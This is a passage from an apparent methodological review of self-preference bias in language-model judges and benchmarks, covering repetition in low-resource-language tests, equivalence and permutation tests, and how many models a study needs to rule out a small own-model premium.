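The researchers measured how repetitive each model was with chrF, which scores how much two texts' character sequences overlap, from 0 to 100. They compared each text with all the others in a set and averaged the five highest scores. In Bemba, GPT's texts scored 37.8 against one another but only about 32 against the other models' texts, a gap of about 6 points. The gap was 3.4 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Claude. GPT also had the largest writing-only bias and Claude the smallest, as the theory predicts, though three models could fall in that order by chance.

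Some of the texts broke down into repetition. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the word "lurawinak" more than 50 times, then translated the passage into a sensible English sentence that ended with "various other activities". The researchers counted a text as broken down if it had at least ten repeated four-word sequences. This happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's.

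Xu and colleagues argue that Gemini repairs its own broken texts better than its rivals do, which inflates its score, but broken text can explain only a small part of the effect. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 broken texts, compared with eight for GPT and five for Claude. Gemini and Claude therefore differ by seven texts out of 400, and even if all seven had moved Gemini from last place to first, its average rank would have improved by less than 0.04. Claude had the largest bias when it both wrote and marked the test, although its own writing never broke down.

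The prompt could also have helped the models that wrote the texts. It asked for a reference translation along with each text, so a model might have avoided sentences it could not translate. Asking for the translation as well did produce texts with better translation scores, especially from Gemini, but such texts may be easier for every model. When the researchers asked for the Bemba texts alone, the average self-bias in the "both" condition went from −0.47 to −0.51, so writing a reference translation at the same time was evidently not the main cause of the bias.

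### Choosing more varied texts

If repetition causes the writing advantage, using more varied texts should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba, the researchers took the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 chosen at random. The table gives the average self-bias of the three models.

| Texts used | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar | −0.247 | −0.455 |
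| 50 at random | −0.167 | −0.405 |
| 50 least similar | −0.107 | −0.372 |

This is the best evidence for the theory, because the bias changed when the researchers changed the texts. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the selected texts may also have differed in length or difficulty.

The effect varied between models. In the writing-only condition, Claude's bias changed most, from −0.205 with the most similar texts to +0.045 with the least similar. The paper's table contradicts its description of Claude's reduction as the more modest one. When the models also did the marking, Gemini's bias fell by 0.15 and Claude's by 0.09, while GPT's hardly changed.

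The filter's value as a remedy should be measured against a random choice of texts. The filter removed about a third of the average bias from writing, but only 8% when the models also marked. It requires a model to write four times as many texts as the test will use. Replacing the marker would probably reduce the bias more.

### Writing in English and other common languages

When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias averaged about zero in all three conditions. Individual figures for the "both" condition ranged from −0.15 to +0.14. The English texts were varied, and the three models' styles were harder to tell apart. GPT's texts were still more like one another than like the other models' texts, but that gap, measured in chrF, fell from 5.8 points to 2.6.

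The same pattern appears when the models only marked and people wrote the texts for both directions. Repetitive writing by a model therefore cannot explain why judges favoured themselves by 0.35 places in one direction and not at all in the other. Another possibility is that a model misreads a Bemba sentence in the same way when it translates and when it marks, and so accepts its own mistake. It would misread English sentences less often. Nobody has tested this explanation, but people who know both languages could check whether the translations that models overrate contain errors of meaning.

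Xu and colleagues also had the models write, answer and mark open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

| Language of the questions | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 | −0.073 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 | −0.059 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 | −0.261 |

The averages support the idea that bias is stronger in languages that models write poorly. The researchers report strong bias with Aymara questions too. GPT seems to be an exception, with a bias of about −0.2 in every language. But GPT's tests gave all three models better ranks than the other tests did. After the same leniency correction as before, its bias is −0.05 in English, −0.13 in Korean and +0.08 in Bemba, so GPT may hardly have favoured itself.

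Translation from Chinese into English is a weaker test of whether a common language removes the bias. Each model again gave itself the highest mark, but by only 0.001 to 0.049 points. Gemini and GPT gave every model an average of at least 5.98 out of 6, which left almost no room for favouritism. Translation out of English is a better test, because these models are unlikely to write near-perfect Bemba or Aymara.

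### Other tests that combine the roles

Combining the roles has caused less trouble in tests of search engines. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found little or no advantage for search systems built on GPT-4 or T5, an older Google model, when the same model had written the queries. In *SynDL* (2024), models wrote queries and GPT-4 also judged which passages were relevant, yet systems based on GPT models did not rank higher. However, Rahmani and colleagues later found that systems based on language models, as a group, do score higher when a model supplies the relevance labels. A search system usually returns passages that somebody else wrote, so the judge isn't marking its own prose, which removes one source of self-preference that exists in translation and chat.

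Newer models can still gain a lot from writing a test. *RankJudge* (2026) measures how well 21 models judge conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. The researchers then had Opus 4.7 write conversations from the same source documents, with the same prompts and checks. Opus rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. On average, the two models ranked 6.5 places higher on their own test than on the other's, although a small change in score can move a model several places when many models score similarly. The other models' ranks barely changed.

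A model can therefore be a useful examiner when it isn't competing. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude each write and mark a Bemba test for three open models, and all three tests ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 last. The average gaps between adjacent models were about 0.5 and 0.75 places. Three models closer in ability would be a harder test of whether the examiners agree.

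## What does a null result show, and how large must a test be to show it?

A study that finds no favouritism shows that any favouritism is small only if the study was precise enough to detect a modest amount. Many studies with null results were not, because they compared only two or three models. One of the most informative null results comes from a reanalysis of 21,828 choices by five models from 2023 and 2024, which rules out an average preference for their own text of more than about four percentage points. Adding models improves precision more than adding questions does, and a new study with 200 choices per pairing of models would need about ten models to rule out a five-point preference.

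### "Not found" and "shown to be small"

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. In a pilot with 27 drafts, the model that wrote a draft accepted valid corrections 84.0% of the time, and so did a model that had not written it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −13.6 to +13.6 percentage points, so the pilot could not rule out that models are ten points less likely to accept corrections to their own work.

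Żatuchin reanalysed models' choices between descriptions and estimated an overall own-model premium of 1.9 points. This estimate is further from zero than the pilot's, but it is much better evidence against strong favouritism because its interval runs only from −0.8 to 4.6.

Researchers often describe both kinds of result as "no effect". *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, cites a count from one journal in which about 38% of articles with non-significant results treated them as evidence that no effect existed. A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true effect were zero. The same data might be just as unsurprising if the true effect were ten points. A large enough study can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no study can show that it is exactly zero.

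The minimum detectable effect depends on a study's design, so researchers can calculate it before they collect any data. For a one-sided test it is about two and a half standard errors, where the standard error measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. Żatuchin's estimate has a standard error of 1.34 points, and he calculates that the design would detect a premium of 3.4 points 80% of the time. His null result doesn't rule out every larger premium, though. The estimate came out above zero, so a true premium of four points is still compatible with the data. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than the minimum detectable effect to which premiums the data exclude.

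### A worked equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the true effect is at least as large as some bound, and asks whether the data contradict this. The version that Lakens recommends consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction:

t(lower) = (estimate + bound) ÷ standard error

t(upper) = (estimate − bound) ÷ standard error

Suppose a premium of less than five points in either direction would not matter. Żatuchin's estimate is 1.9 points with a standard error of 1.34, so the two test statistics are (1.9 + 5) ÷ 1.34 = 5.1 and (1.9 − 5) ÷ 1.34 = −2.3. At the 5% level, with this amount of data, the first must be above 1.68 and the second below −1.68. Both pass, the second with a p-value of about 0.013, so the test supports the conclusion that the premium is within five points of zero.

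With a bound of three points, the second value is (1.9 − 3) ÷ 1.34 = −0.8, which fails. The same data therefore show that the premium is smaller than five points but not that it is smaller than three.

A 90% interval gives the same answer with less arithmetic. It is 90% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate. Here the interval runs from −0.4 to 4.2, which fits inside ±5 but not ±3.

Researchers should choose the bound before they see the data, because afterwards they can always pick one wide enough to contain the interval. If theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect. A benchmark usually offers guidance, because its readers act on gaps between models. If two models are three points apart, a judge with a four-point preference for one of them could reverse their order, so a bound of five points would be too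 wide.

Lakens distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether an effect differs significantly from zero and whether it lies within the bounds. The table gives an example of each, with a bound of five points. The last two are from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which measures how much more often a judge votes for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. Their intervals follow from the published p-values.

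| Result | Estimate and 95% interval | Differs from zero? | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin's own-model premium | +1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) | Not shown | Yes |
| Pilot on corrections, 27 drafts | 0.0 (−13.6 to 13.6) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Llama-3.1-8B judging programs | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B judging mathematics | +20.0 (10 to 30) | Yes | No |

### Żatuchin's three matrices

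The data come from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), in which five models wrote descriptions and also chose between model-written and human-written ones. The earlier figures from this experiment covered only its 109 products, but it also used 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each of these three sets, a five-by-five matrix shows how often each judge chose each writer's text over the human text.

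Żatuchin rebuilt the matrices from the study's public counts, and all 75 cells matched the published values. All values in the table except the trials and p-values are percentages or percentage points.

| Texts | Valid trials | Own cells | Other cells | Premium | 95% interval | p | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 5,419 | 78.8 | 77.5 | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 | 0.24 | 4.5 |
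| Paper abstracts | 4,779 | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 | 0.74 | 4.6 |
| Film summaries | 11,630 | 67.4 | 62.0 | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 | 0.07 | 8.5 |
| All three | 21,828 | – | – | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 | 0.14 | 3.4 |

The pooled result rules out an average premium above about four points but cannot distinguish two points from zero. It also combines three rather different results. On films, judges chose their own text 5.4 points more often than expected, and a premium as large as 12 points remains possible. The film matrix was also the noisiest, so weighting each matrix by its precision would lower the pooled premium from 1.9 to about 0.8 points.

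The judges did share a strong preference for some models' writing. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. This gap of at least 41 points cancels out of the premium because all the judges share it.

The result is about judging, so it doesn't show whether models do better on questions they wrote. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, which newer models surpassed long ago. Żatuchin, the sole author, declares a business interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and how companies should write for models depends partly on whether the models share one taste. The counts are public, so anyone can check his arithmetic.

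### Testing by relabelling the models

Żatuchin's p-values come from an exact test, which makes no assumption about the distribution of the noise. If judges treat their own text like any other, it should not matter which judge counts as "self" for each writer. The test therefore keeps all 25 scores and recalculates the premium for each of the 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers. On products, 29 of the 120 matchings gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so p = 29/120, or 0.24. For the pooled premium, 17 matchings did, so p = 17/120, or 0.14.

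The true matching is always one of the possibilities, so p can never be smaller than one divided by their number.

| Models | Ways of matching them | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 = 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 = 0.008 |

In the earlier example with models A and B, the outside marker's scores gave a premium of +4 points. The only other matching gives −4, so p is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the premium were 40 points.

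With two or three models, this test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Żatuchin's claim that three models are enough to detect a ten-point premium therefore cannot be true of his own exact test.

Researchers with two models can still calculate an interval from the variation between questions, but it shows only how precisely they measured those two models' scores, not whether the gap is related to authorship. A model may do unusually well on one set of questions for reasons that would also help it on an unrelated model's questions. In a five-by-five matrix, the 20 cells that pair a model with another model's questions show how large such chance differences usually are, but a two-by-two matrix has no spare cells for this comparison.

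### Why the number of trials overstates certainty

Chance affinities also make the estimate less precise than one would expect from 21,828 trials. Żatuchin's regression on the individual trials put the pooled premium 3.9 standard errors from zero, which would normally be very strong evidence. But the variance among cells was about four times what random variation between trials could explain, and more than seven times for films. Allowing for this would double the standard error, leaving the premium only about 2 standard errors from zero. The regression also gave the most weight to films, which supplied more than half of the trials and had the least stable results.

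In one cell, GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three separate runs and chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. With 500 trials in each run, chance should move the result by only about two points. The number of invalid answers also rose from 22 to 94 and then to 142, so GPT-3.5 evidently behaved differently from run to run. More trials within one run would have made that run's result more precise without reducing the variation between runs.

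The order of the two texts can also change a cell's value substantially. An early version of *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gave the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time and, in the other 20% of cases, picks the model-written text 90% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders splits the first group of choices evenly between the two texts, so the judge appears to choose model-written text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

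Żatuchin found order effects of this kind in the 27 runs that recorded which text came first. Order decided a median of 40% of the items in a run, and leaving those items out changed a cell's score by 14.5 points on average and by 42 points at most. In the four matrix rows he could check, order decided 42% of the items involving a judge's own text and 41% of the others, so it does not seem to have created or hidden an advantage for own text.

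But even an evenly spread habit of choosing by order makes a premium look smaller. If 40% of choices depend only on order, a five-point premium among the rest appears as three points across all choices. An upper limit of 4.2 points across all choices therefore means an upper limit of about seven points among the choices that depended on the text.

### How many models and how many trials

Żatuchin's formula for the standard error of the premium separates the two kinds of noise:

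standard error = √[(s² + p(1 − p)/n) ÷ (k − 1)]

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of trials in each cell, and p is the typical score as a proportion. The term s is the noise that affects a cell as a whole, which more trials do not reduce.

The expression in round brackets is the variance of one cell, v. The average of the k own cells has variance v/k, and the average of the other k(k − 1) cells has variance v/[k(k − 1)]. The premium is the difference between these averages, so its variance is the sum of their variances, v/(k − 1).

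Żatuchin's data suggest s = 0.037, and 0.7 is a typical score. With 200 trials per cell, s² is 0.00137 and p(1 − p)/n is 0.21/200 = 0.00105, which add up to 0.00242. The standard errors for five and ten models are therefore

five models: √(0.00242 ÷ 4) = 0.0246, or 2.5 percentage points

ten models: √(0.00242 ÷ 9) = 0.0164, or 1.6 percentage points

More trials reduce only the 0.00105 term. A test with five models and unlimited trials would still have a standard error of 1.85 points, about the same as a test with eight models and 200 trials per cell.

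The next table extends the calculation. To be detected with 80% probability, a premium must be about 2.5 standard errors. To show with the same probability that the premium lies within a bound in both directions, the bound must be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, by Lakens's formula, if the true premium is zero.

| Models | Trials per cell | Total trials | Standard error | Smallest premium detected 80% of the time | Narrowest bound met 80% of the time |
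|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 6.1 | ±7.2 |
| 5 | 800 | 20,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | ±5.9 |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 4.1 | ±4.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 | ±3.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 80,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 | ±3.3 |

A test with 20,000 trials gives a more precise estimate if it uses ten models rather than five. Twenty models with 200 trials per cell also give a more precise estimate than ten with 1,000 per cell, and need fewer trials in total.

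These figures depend heavily on s, which ranged from about zero for paper abstracts to 0.059 for films. At 0.059, the smallest premium that ten models with 200 trials per cell could detect is 5.6 points instead of 4.1. A matrix of right and wrong answers, or of marks out of ten, will have its own value of s, and estimating it requires a pilot.

### A plan for a new study

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest premium that would matter, such as the smallest gap between two models that readers would act on.
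2. Run a pilot to estimate s, repeating some cells on another day. Replace any test on which most models score near the top or bottom of the scale.
3. Include at least ten models, with two or more from each of several developers.
4. For choices between two answers, use about 100 items in both orders, which gives 200 trials per cell. Record the order and any invalid response for every trial.
5. If models write the questions, test the rejected drafts too.
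6. Report the average premium with its 90% and 95% intervals, the result of the relabelling test, and a separate premium for each model. Ten models have more than 3.6 million possible matchings, so use a random sample of them.

### Reasons for finding nothing

The simplest reason a null result can be inconclusive is that the test included too few models. In ProMQA, Hasegawa and colleagues saw no sign that the two models they compared favoured questions they had written themselves, but the data are also consistent with an average advantage of up to three points.

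Scores near the top of a scale can also hide favouritism, as in Xu and colleagues' test of translation from Chinese into English, and so can scores near the bottom. Yang and colleagues counted a judge as preferring an answer only if it chose that answer whichever order the two were shown in. Llama-3.2-3B did this for 0.7% of its own answers and 0.7% of other models' answers. The difference is almost zero only because the judge hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders.

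Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. Of the 20 judges in that study, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. The biases ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but averaged less than two points. An average premium near zero, like Żatuchin's, is therefore compatible with large biases in individual models.

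A verifier may have removed the cause of the favouritism before the test began, as the people who corrected ProMQA's answer key may have done.

Some tasks leave a judge little room for favouritism, which may explain the null result in Guey and Bougault's main study. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote answers to prompts with simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When an answer broke a rule, the researchers found an edit that a checking program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the answer then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also chose whether to accept it, but in a new conversation.

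Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the fixes and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −12.9 to +2.7. A judge has little discretion over whether a text is in capital letters, so the result may not apply to judgements of style or argument. Guey and Bougault also left out the strongest models, which break too few of these rules to provide enough drafts.

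Guey and Bougault conclude that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. That figure matches the end of the interval where writers accept corrections more readily than other models do. If models defended their own work, the difference would be positive, and the interval ends at 2.7 points in that direction. But this tighter limit may be misleading, because the comparison models differed in strictness. They rejected 8.8% of the fixes to GPT-4o mini's drafts and 43.6% of the fixes to Llama's, while the four writers each rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. A strict comparison model makes a writer look open to correction even if the writer is defending its own work. Guey and Bougault recommend having all the other model families judge each draft.

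A panel with few or no related models cannot show whether models favour their relatives. The only related pair in Laurito and colleagues' experiment was GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected. This figure comes from only two cells in each matrix, so it is too imprecise to count against the family preference of three to eight points that Awuni and colleagues found in other models.

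### What a positive result leaves open

Favouritism can be statistically significant and still small. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Llama-3.1-8B's excess in programming was significant (p = 0.014, from 107 wrong answers) but only one point. Qwen2.5-7B's excess in mathematics was 9.4 points, but a reader who looked only for significant results would overlook it, because it came from only 29 wrong answers and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

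A positive premium may also have a cause other than self-preference. Żatuchin applied his test to a four-by-four matrix from Tan and colleagues, who gave models a question with two background passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Each cell measures how strongly a model relied on the model-written passage. The premium was 0.148, and p was 1/24, the lowest value possible with four models. But the interval for the premium ran from 0.001 to 0.296, so the true value could be anywhere from negligible to twice the estimate.

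Much of the apparent preference for a model's own passages extended to passages by related models. The average score was 0.595 when a model read its own passage, 0.555 when it read one by a related model and 0.393 when it read one by an unrelated model. A model's own passage also tends to repeat claims the model would make without it, so the experiment cannot show whether a model relied on the passage because of who wrote it or because the content agreed with those claims.
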